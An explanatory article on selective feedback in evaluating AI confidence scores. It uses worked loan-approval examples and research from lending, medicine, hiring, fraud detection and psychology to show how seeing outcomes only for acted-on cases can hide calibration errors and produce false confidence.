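# Learning how reliable an AI is when outcomes are seen only for the cases acted on

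## How decisions determine which outcomes are seen

Selective feedback occurs when people learn how a prediction turned out only if they act on it. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Loan officers, doctors, recruiters and fraud analysts may all see an AI's prediction before deciding. Over months of such decisions, they judge how far to trust the AI based on the outcomes their own decisions revealed.

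### One loan officer and one score

Suppose a loan officer has 1,000 applications. An AI gives each applicant a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to its prediction for that case, such as "90% likely to repay". The officer approves everyone who scores 80% or more, so 80% is the cut-off, the score at or above which a case gets the action that reveals its outcome. Here the action is making a loan, and each application that gets one is an acted-on case. Sorting the applicants by the officer's decision and by whether they would repay a loan gives four cells (the numbers are invented).

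| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 340 (seen) | 60 (seen) | 400 |
| **Rejected** | 300 (never seen) | 300 (never seen) | 600 |
| **All applicants** | 640 (never seen) | 360 (never seen) | 1,000 |

The bank's records contain the top row. The officer knows that 600 people left without a loan, but not how many of them would have repaid one. The officer can't calculate the column totals either, because they require both rows.

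Three ratios recur below. The base rate is the share of all cases, acted on or not, that have the outcome in question. Here, 640 of 1,000 applicants would repay, so the base rate is 64%. The selection ratio is the share of all cases that the officer acts on, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The hit rate is the share of acted-on cases that turn out as predicted, here 340 of 400, or 85%. The officer can calculate the selection ratio and the hit rate from the books, but not the base rate.

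Each row contains a different kind of mistake, and each kind harms a different party. The 60 approved applicants who default cost the bank money, and the bank notices. The 300 rejected applicants who would have repaid go without a loan, and none of them can prove the bank was wrong. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes this point from his experience advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that the human loan officers had made, he could check its decision against the repayment data. When the AI would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment data to check.

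### Reading a calibration curve

An AI's scores are calibrated when they match how often its predictions come true, so that about 90% of the cases scored 90% turn out as predicted. Calibration is a property of groups of cases. If one applicant scores 90% for repayment and then defaults, that is no evidence of a fault, because about one in ten applicants with that score should default.

To check calibration, one sorts the cases by score, works out what share of each group turned out as predicted, and plots that share against the score. Scores run along the bottom of the graph and observed frequencies up the side. A perfectly calibrated AI gives points on the diagonal. The same 1,000 applicants, sorted this way, look like this:

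| Confidence score | Applicants | Would repay | Frequency | Can the officer plot this point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% | Yes |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% | Yes |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | No |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | No |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% | No |

Every point lies on the diagonal, so this AI is well calibrated. If only 150 of the 200 people in the top group had repaid, that group's point would drop to 75%, and the AI would be overconfident there by 15 percentage points. A point above the diagonal means the AI is underconfident for that group. Points for small groups can fall off the diagonal by chance. If the top group had 20 loans instead of 200, 16 or fewer would be repaid about 13% of the time, even if the 90% score were perfectly calibrated.

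A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. An AI that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 64% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them.

The last column of the table shows the effect of selective feedback. With the cut-off at 80%, the officer can plot only the two points at the top right of the graph, because the outcomes for the other 600 applicants are not seen.

### The selective labels problem

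Machine learning researchers met the same gap when they tested whether algorithms predict better than people. They call the recorded outcome of a case its label. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called data selectively labelled when the observed outcomes are "a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". Their main example was bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing them. Because judges choose whom to release, released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, and a model's accuracy on them may not hold for those detained. The paper also proposed a way to compare models with judges using the differences between judges.

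"Selective labels" and "selective feedback" both refer to seeing outcomes only for the cases acted on, but the first term treats this as a flaw in a dataset and the second as the situation of a person trying to learn.

The judge's decision may not be the only one that determines which outcomes are seen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how the judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then posts it or does not. Whether an outcome enters the data can therefore depend on the defendant's ability to raise the money.

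De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use *X* for the recorded facts about a case, *Y* for the outcome, and *D* = 1 for a decision that reveals the outcome. The goal is to estimate *P*(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the facts. A model trained on past records instead estimates *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of the outcome given both the facts and the decision to act.

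The second quantity can fail to match the first in more than one way. Under a strict rule, some kinds of case never get the action, so the second quantity does not exist for them. De-Arteaga and her colleagues mention New Hampshire, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is ever released, more years of data will not help. The loan officer's 80% cut-off has the same effect on everyone who scores below it.

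Discretion causes a different problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose staff reject applicants with a county court judgment against them, even when their scores are high enough for approval. The scoring model has no data on these judgments. If the judgments do predict default, the applicants approved at a score of 90% will repay more often than all applicants with that score would have. The officer can then plot a repayment rate at 90%, but it will be too high.

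In medicine, diagnostic researchers have long warned of verification bias, the error of judging a test only by the patients whose true condition was later established. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a blocked or narrowed coronary artery. Confirming the diagnosis takes an invasive test, catheterisation. A patient whose ECG looks normal usually gets that test only because something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, alarmed the doctor. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore sicker than untested patients with the same tracing, and a model trained on the tested patients can learn to treat a normal-looking ECG as a warning.

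Schubert and his colleagues measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not; guessing scores 0.5. Three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in, and the two sets of scores are therefore not fully comparable. But models trained only on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 among untested patients, which suggests that the stand-in is not the main reason for the low scores.

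### Biopsies, hiring, hotlines and fraud

The table applies to many other kinds of work, though the action that reveals the outcome and the person who learns it vary. A lender acts on the cases that look good, while a clinic acts on the cases that look bad. In both, a high score for the outcome in question leads to the action, which then reveals the actual outcome.

In prostate cancer, the action is a biopsy, and the outcome is seen when a laboratory examines the tissue. Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, tested an AI score on 252 men from six British centres. Doctors had sent 137 of them for biopsy, and 79 had significant cancer. The researchers calculated that the AI would have spared 28 men a biopsy and missed one cancer, which they could do because those men had been biopsied. They assumed that men with a negative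 scan and no biopsy had no significant cancer. This convention is common and perhaps reasonable, but it records a negative result for men whose tissue nobody examined.

Each stage of hiring reduces the number of applicants whose outcomes the employer sees. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses records of 88,666 applications to a large American company. Recruiters there reject 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 90% of interviews end without a hire. With some 200 applications for each opening, about ten people are interviewed and one is hired. The company learns nothing more about the other 190. The interviewers and the hiring team learn whether each candidate they interview is worth an offer. They find out how well a new employee does the job only later, from performance ratings and promotions, and the study had those for only a small number of the people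 hired.

Similarly, child-protection hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible maltreatment to screen in for investigation. De-Arteaga and her colleagues had data on 83,311 of these reports. Their outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days, and they could observe it only for the reports that a worker had screened in.

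*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes fraud checks in which an institution approves transactions with low fraud scores, sends doubtful ones to an analyst and blocks those with high scores. The analyst investigates the doubtful transactions to find out whether they were fraudulent. Very few transactions may be investigated. In the card-fraud system of *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the software raises a small fixed number of alerts each day, and only those alerts lead to an investigation. Fraud among the approved transactions surfaces later, when a customer disputes a charge or a bank reverses it. If a blocked transaction was an honest purchase, the block prevented the outcome that would have shown this, so the institution doesn't find out unless someone audits the case.

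### Outcomes never seen, seen late, or changed

It is easy to run together three different reasons why a record may fail to match the predictions.

An outcome may never be seen. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes in a footnote between missing outcomes that exist but are hidden and those that never come to exist. A tumour exists whether or not anyone takes a biopsy, but if a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment or default to observe. The refused applicant might borrow elsewhere, but that would be a different loan on different terms.

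Some hidden outcomes are eventually seen, but only after a delay. A patient with a negative scan, for example, may return a year later with symptoms. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* cites a study in which 59% of patients with negative scans had no biopsy, but the researchers followed negative cases for two years. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts the wait for a reliable fraud label at weeks to months, and investigators reach only some of the cases. Waiting solves only part of the problem, because an outcome that arrives in June describes how fraudsters behaved in March. Deng proves that an institution cannot guarantee any limit on the error rate of its current automatic decisions without assuming something about how much has changed in the meantime.

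An action can also alter the outcome it reveals. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the example of a patient who gets early treatment because a model marks them as high-risk, and who never falls ill. The record then shows a false alarm, though the warning may have been right. A decision can both hide and alter outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where the treatment decision determines which patients have an observable recovery. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, they cannot learn from the death that follows whether they were right.

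The loan officer's 600 refusals belong to the first group. Waiting will not reveal their outcomes, and in the simple version of the example, getting a loan doesn't change how reliable a borrower is. After a year, the officer has seen 340 of 400 loans repaid and has learned nothing about how the refused applicants would have done. Researchers broadly agree on what can be calculated from such a record, but they disagree about what people come to believe about the score when they see only the outcomes of approved loans.

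## What a record of approved cases can and cannot show about a confidence score

A loan officer with good records can compare an AI's confidence scores with how many borrowers repaid. How useful the comparison is depends on why some applicants got loans and others didn't. In one of the two invented examples below, the officer follows only the score. In the other, the officer knows something the AI does not.

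### When the score alone decides

An AI sorts 1,000 applicants into five bands of 200, and the officer approves everyone with a score of 70% or more.

| Confidence score | Applicants | Would repay | True rate | Gap (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0 | Approved |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0 | Approved |
| 50% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 | Rejected |
| 30% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 30 | Rejected |
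| 10% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 40 | Rejected |

The officer makes 400 loans and 320 borrowers repay, a hit rate of 80%. The average score of those borrowers is also 80%, and both approved bands lie exactly on the diagonal of the calibration curve, so the loan records give the officer no reason to doubt the AI. Yet across all five bands, the score differs from the true repayment rate by an average of 16 percentage points, and every error is an underestimate. The scores imply that 180 of the 600 rejected applicants would have repaid, but 340 would have.

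The bank loses business because of this error. Suppose a loan makes money at any repayment rate above 55%. A bank that believed the scores would set its cut-off at 55% and refuse the 400 applicants in the 30% and 50% bands. Of those applicants, 60% would have repaid, but the bank would never find that out.

The same lending records are also consistent with very different AIs. If the three rejected bands would have repaid at 50%, 30% and 10%, the AI is perfectly calibrated, but if none of the 600 would have repaid, it is overconfident by an average of 18 points. The base rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Another year of lending under the same cut-off would give more precise repayment rates for the two upper bands but would not narrow this range.

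*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a starker case. Outcomes are known for a quarter of a population whose members all look the same in the data, and half of the known outcomes are positive. One model always predicts "yes" and another always predicts "no", so each is wrong in half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is negative, the "no" model is wrong in one case in eight across the whole population, and the "yes" model in seven in eight. If every hidden outcome is positive, these error rates are reversed. Most lenders know enough to rule out such extremes, but that knowledge has to come from outside the records of approved loans.

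A score is meant to tell applicants apart, so a large difference between approved applicants and the rest doesn't by itself mean the score is faulty. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a company making small loans in Spain, where 39% of normally approved loans went bad. The company had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused, and 66% of those went bad. A perfectly calibrated score could produce that difference, but the normally approved loans can't show whether the company's score was calibrated.

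### When the officer knows more than the AI

Now suppose 200 applicants all have a score of 90%. Only 140 of them would repay, so the AI is overconfident by 20 points. The officer phones employers and hears that some applicants are about to lose their jobs, so the officer turns down 45 of the 60 who would not repay, along with 5 who would.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total | Repayment rate |
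|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 135 | 15 | 150 | 90% |
| **Rejected** | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |
| **All with a 90% score** | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |

Of the 150 borrowers, 135 repay, which is exactly 90%. The calibration curve shows no error at this score, even though the AI is wrong by 20 points. The officer's phone calls produced the match. A less perceptive officer, who caught only 30 of the bad risks and turned away the same 5 good ones, would have approved 165 people and seen 82% of them repay. The AI's apparent calibration therefore depends on how well the officer screens applicants.

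Suppose the bank concludes from this record that a 90% score can be trusted, and lets software approve everyone with that score. The bank now makes 200 loans instead of 150, and defaults rise from 15 to 60. The repayment rate drops to 70%, although neither the AI nor the applicants have changed. The same thing happens if the officer retires and the replacement doesn't make the calls.

Something like this may have happened on a large scale in American mortgage lending. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. The paper distinguishes hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as the chance that a borrower will soon lose a job, which a lender can learn but cannot prove to an outsider. A lender who plans to sell the loan has little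 reason to collect soft information, because the buyer can't verify it.

The researchers fitted a model of default to loans from 1997 to 2000, using only hard information. It predicted too few defaults among loans issued from 2001 onwards, and the shortfall grew as loan sales became more common. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information matters most, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. As a check, they fitted a model to the earliest loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales rose sharply, and found that its errors averaged about zero.

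Falling house prices also caused defaults in the later years. When Rajan and his colleagues allowed for price changes and kept refitting the model to recent loans, about half of the error remained. They inferred that lenders had stopped gathering soft information, partly from interest rates, rather than observing it directly. Credit scores and loan size relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. In a later version of the paper, Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015) reported that a loan's interest rate also became a worse predictor of default as loan sales increased, as one would expect if lenders were using less of their own knowledge to set rates. Although this evidence is indirect, the model's errors occurred where the explanation predicts.

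### The rule behind both examples

Write *s* for the score, *Y* = 1 for repayment and *D* = 1 for approval. Bayes' rule connects the repayment rate that the officer sees at a given score to the true rate at that score:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *s*, *D* = 1) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *s*) × *P*(*D* = 1 | *s*, *Y* = 1) / *P*(*D* = 1 | *s*)

The left side is the repayment rate among approved applicants with score *s*, and the first term on the right is the repayment rate among all applicants with that score. The fraction is the approval rate for applicants with that score who would repay, divided by the approval rate for everyone with that score. In the second example, the officer approved 135 of the 140 good risks, or 96.4%, and 150 of all 200 applicants, or 75%. The fraction is therefore 1.286, and multiplying it by the true repayment rate of 70% gives 90%.

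If approval depends on the score alone, good and bad risks with the same score have the same chance of a loan. The fraction then equals 1, so the officer sees the true rate. This still holds if the bank can fund only half of the people at some score and picks them by lottery. At scores where the bank approves no one, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no result.

The rule is often easier to use with odds, and Schubert and colleagues apply it in that form to hospital tests. The odds among selected cases equal the true odds multiplied by the selection rate of those who have the outcome, divided by the selection rate of those who don't. The officer approved 96.4% of the good risks and 25% of the bad ones, a ratio of about 3.86. The true odds of repayment were 7 to 3, and multiplying them by 3.86 gives odds of 9 to 1 among approved applicants, a repayment rate of 90%.

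Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lost in the Funnel* that a calibrated score stays calibrated among the selected cases if and only if selection is uncorrelated with the outcome among cases that share a score. This condition can hold even when the person selecting looks at more than the score. If the score already reflects everything the application form reveals about the outcome, an officer who rereads the form and overrules some scores won't distort the calibration curve. Distortion comes from selecting on information about the outcome that the score leaves out.

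No real score uses its information perfectly, so Somani and his colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 16.5 million records from the advertising company Criteo, calibrated a score for whether a person would click, and simulated a second program that selected 10% of the cases. When the second program used the same information as the score, selection moved the average gap between outcomes and scores by less than one percentage point. When it also used information withheld from the score, the gap moved by about 7 points, upwards or downwards depending on which cases the program favoured. Such extra information distorts the curve only as far as it helps to predict the outcome, and on records of video recommendations it moved the gap by less than a point.

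### Which errors stay hidden

With a strict cut-off and no private knowledge, the bank discovers errors only in the scores above the cut-off. Scores that are too high are therefore easier to discover than scores that are too low, because overestimates can lift applicants over the cut-off and underestimates can drop them below it.

Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whom an AI gives at least a 70% chance of repaying. Two groups of 200 applicants would each repay 60% of the time. The AI gives one group a score of 80%, so the bank lends to them and expects 40 defaults. It gets 80 and learns that something is wrong. The other group gets a score of 40% and no loans. Both scores are wrong by 20 points, but the bank can detect the error only in the group whose scores were too high.

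Scores below the cut-off can also be too high. If applicants with a score of 50% would repay only 20% of the time, the bank doesn't find out, but it was still right to refuse them. The error starts to matter if the bank lowers its cut-off.

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry in software that updates itself after each loan. The software corrects its wrong approvals because the defaults enter the data and lower the scores of similar applicants. Wrong rejections add nothing to the data, so the software keeps making them, and the cost grows for as long as it runs. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) likewise finds that a model may never correct its wrong rejections, even with continual feedback.

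Retraining on approved applicants can even make the hidden errors worse. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which everyone would repay, but the model approves only one type of applicant, who make up 10% of the total. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the scores of the approved type and lowers those of the rejected type. After all the approved applicants repay, retraining sets the number to its maximum, which lowers the scores of the other 90% as far as possible. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have set the number to zero and given both types a score of 50%. The example is artificial, since few real models are that rigid, but it shows that retraining on a perfect repayment record can make a model's scores less accurate.

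The rule applies only to the score that was used to select the cases. Suppose a bank replaces its AI and tests the new one on loans that the old one approved. If the old score contains information about repayment that the new score lacks, selection by the old AI distorts the new AI's curve, just as the officer's phone calls did. Kozodoi and his colleagues mention that this can happen when a privacy law forbids the lender to use data that the earlier model relied on.

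They also simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on its own approved applicants. Tested on past approvals, the model appeared to choose borrowers with a default rate of 1.4%, but the rate was about 21% among the borrowers it would have chosen from all applicants. The lender had no private information, but its earlier models had already turned away many of the bad risks that would have exposed the later model's mistakes.

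### Five ways of selecting cases for a perfect model

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) ran a simulation that separates these effects. They generated 10,000 cases, each with two features and a yes-or-no outcome. A formula set the probability of a "yes" from the features, and the model used the same formula to compute its scores, so the scores were perfectly calibrated. The researchers then hid some outcomes in five different ways and measured the model's performance on the cases whose outcomes were still visible.

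In one version, the researchers kept each outcome with a 50% chance. In another, they kept mostly hard cases, with scores near 50%, and in a third they kept mostly easy cases, with scores near 0% or 100%. In the last two versions, they selected by outcome, keeping all the negative outcomes and half of the positive ones in one, and all the positive outcomes and half of the negative ones in the other.

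They tracked several measures. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive, here by giving them a score above 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of cases labelled positive that are in fact positive. The ranking measure, which Schubert and his colleagues also used, is the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one.

| Outcomes kept | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Ranking | Calibration curve |
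|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | On the diagonal |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | On the diagonal |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | On the diagonal |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | On the diagonal |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Scores look too high |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Scores look too low |

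Selecting hard or easy cases did not change the calibration curve, as expected from the rule, because selection depended only on how far the score was from 50%. The curve only became less precise where few outcomes remained. But sensitivity pools cases with different scores, so it changes with the mix. Hard cases have scores near 50%, where even a perfect model is right only slightly more than half the time. Selecting them lowered sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.63, while selecting easy cases raised it to 0.85.

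Choosing by outcome had the opposite effect. Sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases, so losing a random half of them makes the estimate noisier without shifting it. The calibration curve does shift, by an amount the odds rule gives. Where the model's score is 50%, the true odds are 1 to 1. Hiding half the positives makes them 1 to 2, so the observed frequency is 33%, and hiding half the negatives makes it 67%. The same calculation explains the changes in positive predictive value. Hiding half the positives turns odds of 3 to 1 into 3 to 2, or 60%, close to the 61% the researchers measured.

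An accurate calibration curve therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of sensitivity, or vice versa. The simulation is simpler than practice, where selection usually depends on both the score and other factors. Nobody can select cases by an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but a well-informed loan officer who has approved 96% of the good risks and 25% of the bad ones comes close.

Corbin and his colleagues kept their model fixed. They point out that a model fitted only to cases selected by their outcomes could have had a calibration curve that looked right while its scores were wrong for the population as a whole. The mortgage model had this weakness. It fitted the early loans well because lenders had already screened them.

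The amount of distortion depends on how strongly private information drives selection. In a simulation by Schubert and his colleagues, 70% of the cases of a disease didn't show up in the model's data, but doctors could detect other signs of them. The researchers moved the testing policy in steps from random to fully guided by those signs and the model's data, and checked how well scores learned from tested patients ranked untested ones. The scores were useful at first, but their performance fell sharply once the policy was about 40% of the way to fully guided testing. At about 60%, they did worse than guessing, tending to rank patients with the disease below those without it.

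### When a good score looks bad

In the cases so far, selection has usually made the AI look better than it is, but it can also make an AI look worse. In the earlier example, 140 of the 200 applicants would repay, so a better AI would have given them the correct score of 70%. If the officer made the same phone calls and the same 150 loans, 90% of the borrowers would still repay, and the better AI would look underconfident by 20 points. A bank that compared the two AIs on this record would pick the overconfident one.

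Applicants' choices can shift the curve in the opposite direction. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that people probably decide whether to accept a loan offer based partly on private information. Suppose a bank offers loans to 200 people, each with a correct score of 90%. Of the 180 who would repay, 100 find a cheaper loan elsewhere. The other 80 accept, and so do all 20 who will default. The bank sees a repayment rate of 80% and may conclude that a well-calibrated AI is overconfident.

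Somani and his colleagues measured a case of this kind at Microsoft's advertising business. An AI scored how likely each ad was to be relevant to a search, other software filtered the ads, and the remaining ads went into an auction. The researchers could judge the relevance of ads that nobody ever saw, so unlike a lender, they had outcomes on both sides of the filter. Before filtering, the AI's scores were off by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points on average. After filtering, the same AI's scores were off by 7.8 to 8.1 points. Among the highest scores, the share of relevant ads was 6 to 24 points below the score. Someone who saw only the ads that passed the filter would have blamed the AI for the added error.

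A good model can also look worse than it is when the record contains only doubtful cases. This happens if people act on the AI's confident predictions by skipping the check that would reveal the outcome. Corbin and his colleagues simulated alerts about unnecessary laboratory tests, and their results suggest that a hospital could wrongly scrap a useful model for this reason.

Effective treatment can also make a correct risk score look too high, by changing outcomes rather than hiding them (Neher and Wolfson, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, 2026).

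### Telling the situations apart

An officer whose curve lies on the diagonal wants to know whether the score is right or whether someone's judgement has hidden its errors. Statisticians often assume that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is seen is unrelated to what it was. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) states this assumption openly and notes that the observed data cannot directly test it. A direct test would require the missing outcomes.

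Knowing how the decisions were made helps more. Kozodoi and his colleagues thought private judgement played little part at the lender they studied, because software handled the approvals from start to finish and a correction method designed for decisions that rest on unrecorded information had performed poorly on the lender's data. A bank can also count how many applicants it refused at each score. In the first example, everyone at or above the cut-off got a loan, so the two upper points on the curve are sound. In the second, 50 of the 200 people with a score of 90% did not, so something besides the score must have influenced the decisions. The count doesn't show whether that other factor was related to repayment, since a bank that had run out of money would also have refused people.

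The count does limit how wrong the score can be. With 135 repayments among 150 loans and 50 unknown outcomes, the group contains between 135 and 185 good risks, so the true rate is between 67.5% and 92.5%. The observed rate of 90% is near the top of that range, and the true rate of 70% is near the bottom.

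## The view that success among chosen cases breeds false confidence

Few loan officers work out how many of the people they refused might have repaid. They see that most of their loans turn out well, and it is natural to take this as a sign that the AI's scores, or their own decisions, are good. Psychologists call confidence that exceeds people's actual ability to predict an "illusion of validity". On this view, the illusion begins with how people interpret evidence, and experience doesn't correct it because they see outcomes only for the cases they acted on.

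### Where the confidence comes from

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) named the illusion in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They argued that people predict whichever outcome most resembles the evidence. In one study, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable young man fond of corny puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although another group estimated that about three times as many students were in humanities and education. The sketch came from projective personality tests, which the students doubted. Their median guess was that such tests would identify a person's field 23% of the time.

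On this account, people's confidence in a prediction depends on how well it fits the evidence, and the fit seems best when all the evidence points the same way. People predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C. But pieces of evidence often agree because they contain the same information. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told them that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that scores in one pair usually agreed while scores in the other pair were unrelated.

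The unrelated pair predicts grades better because its second test adds new information. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two unrelated tests together reach a correlation of 0.57, but two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42. The participants were nevertheless more confident when they predicted from the correlated tests. A loan officer may make the same mistake when the AI's score matches a good first impression. If both come from the same application form, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

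Knowing about the illusion doesn't necessarily remove it. Officers on an Israeli army selection board knew of research that put the correlation between their assessments and later performance at about 0.2 to 0.4. With correlations that low, they should have predicted grades close to the average for most candidates, but the grades they predicted for more than 200 candidates varied about as much as the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures.

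Kahneman and Tversky didn't tell participants how the predictions turned out, so their experiments help explain why people are confident at first, but not why they stay confident after years of seeing results.

### Why experience fails to correct it

The decision researchers Einhorn and Hogarth took up that problem in *Psychological Review* in 1978. They considered judgements that lead to an action, such as hiring someone, where the action's outcome later serves as a test of the judgement. They restated the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981).

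In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people remember how many times something happened rather than the proportion of times it happened. To judge the proportion, they must also keep track of the times it didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. People also seldom look for evidence against what they believe. Einhorn and Hogarth ask, for example, how many readers test their political views by buying newspapers that oppose them.

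Even a more careful employer has outcomes only for the people hired, and so can calculate only the hit rate. The hit rate depends partly on the validity of the employer's judgement, meaning how closely it correlates with the outcome. But it also depends on the base rate, the selection ratio, and anything the employer does after hiring that helps new employees succeed. These other factors can produce a good record for someone who cannot judge applicants.

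### A worthless score with an 80% hit rate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 800 of them would repay. An AI gives each applicant a score unrelated to repayment, and a loan officer approves the 200 with the highest scores.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| **Rejected** | 640 | 160 | 800 | 80% |
| **All applicants** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

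The officer sees that four in five loans were repaid. Choosing applicants at random would have done as well, but the officer can't see this because the records omit the 640 good applicants who were rejected.

The AI can even look well calibrated when its scores are worthless. Suppose 80% of approved applicants repay, and the AI scored half of them at 90% and the other half at 70%. The average score is then 80%, the same as the hit rate. An officer who compared the two halves would see that both repaid at 80%, which suggests that the scores don't predict repayment. The records can therefore reveal a worthless score if there are enough loans and the approved scores differ enough. Einhorn and Hogarth's argument applies to someone who looks only at the overall hit rate.

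### A weak score and a stricter cut-off

Most scores have some validity. In 1939, H.C. Taylor and J.T. Russell published tables, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, that give the share of new employees who will prove satisfactory for any combination of validity, base rate and selection ratio. The program *Taylor Russell Tables* calculates the same figures by treating the score and the outcome as two correlated bell curves. With a base rate of 80%, that method gives these hit rates:

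| Correlation between score and outcome | Top 50% approved | Top 20% approved | Top 5% approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The Israeli officers had a correlation of about 0.3. If the bank uses a score with that correlation to approve the top 200 of 1,000 applicants, about 181 repay, a hit rate of 90%. About 619 of the 800 rejected applicants, or 77%, would also have repaid. The AI's contribution is the 13-point difference between the two rates, but the bank officer sees only the 90%.

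Now suppose the bank runs short of money and approves only the top 50. About 47 repay, so the hit rate rises to 94%. The AI has not improved, and the bank now turns away 753 good applicants instead of 619. Someone who watched only the hit rate might conclude that the AI or the bank's officers were getting better.

A low base rate has the opposite effect. If only 20% of all cases would succeed, a score with a correlation of 0.5 gives a hit rate of about 44% among the top fifth. That is more than twice the rate from random selection, but it looks much worse than the 80% that a worthless score achieves when 80% of applicants are good. At a base rate of 5%, a worthless score has a hit rate of 5% at every cut-off, and nobody would mistake that for skill. If Einhorn and Hogarth are right, false confidence should be common where most cases succeed anyway, such as in ordinary lending, and less common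 where success is rare.

### How confidence builds up

Einhorn and Hogarth turned the argument into a formal model. It generated outcomes from the validity of the judgement and from features of the task such as the base rate. Confidence then depended on how many successes and failures the person saw, with successes given more weight. They found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

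A simple calculation, not their equation, shows why the weighting matters. Suppose a failure makes a quarter of the impression that a success does. The officer with the worthless score has 160 successes and 40 failures, but the failures feel like 10, so the score seems right 94% of the time. If only half of all applicants would repay, the officer would see 100 successes and 100 failures, and the score would still seem right 80% of the time. More years of lending would add more successes and make the officer more confident.

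If a failure made four times the impression of a success, the officer with 160 successes and 40 failures would feel that the score was right only half the time. Such weighting is plausible in lending, where one default can wipe out the profit from many good loans. The model therefore needs evidence about how people in each job weigh failures, which may differ between a lender and a recruiter.

### When the action produces the success

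Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service. If better service brings bigger tips, the tips confirm his predictions whether or not he has any skill.

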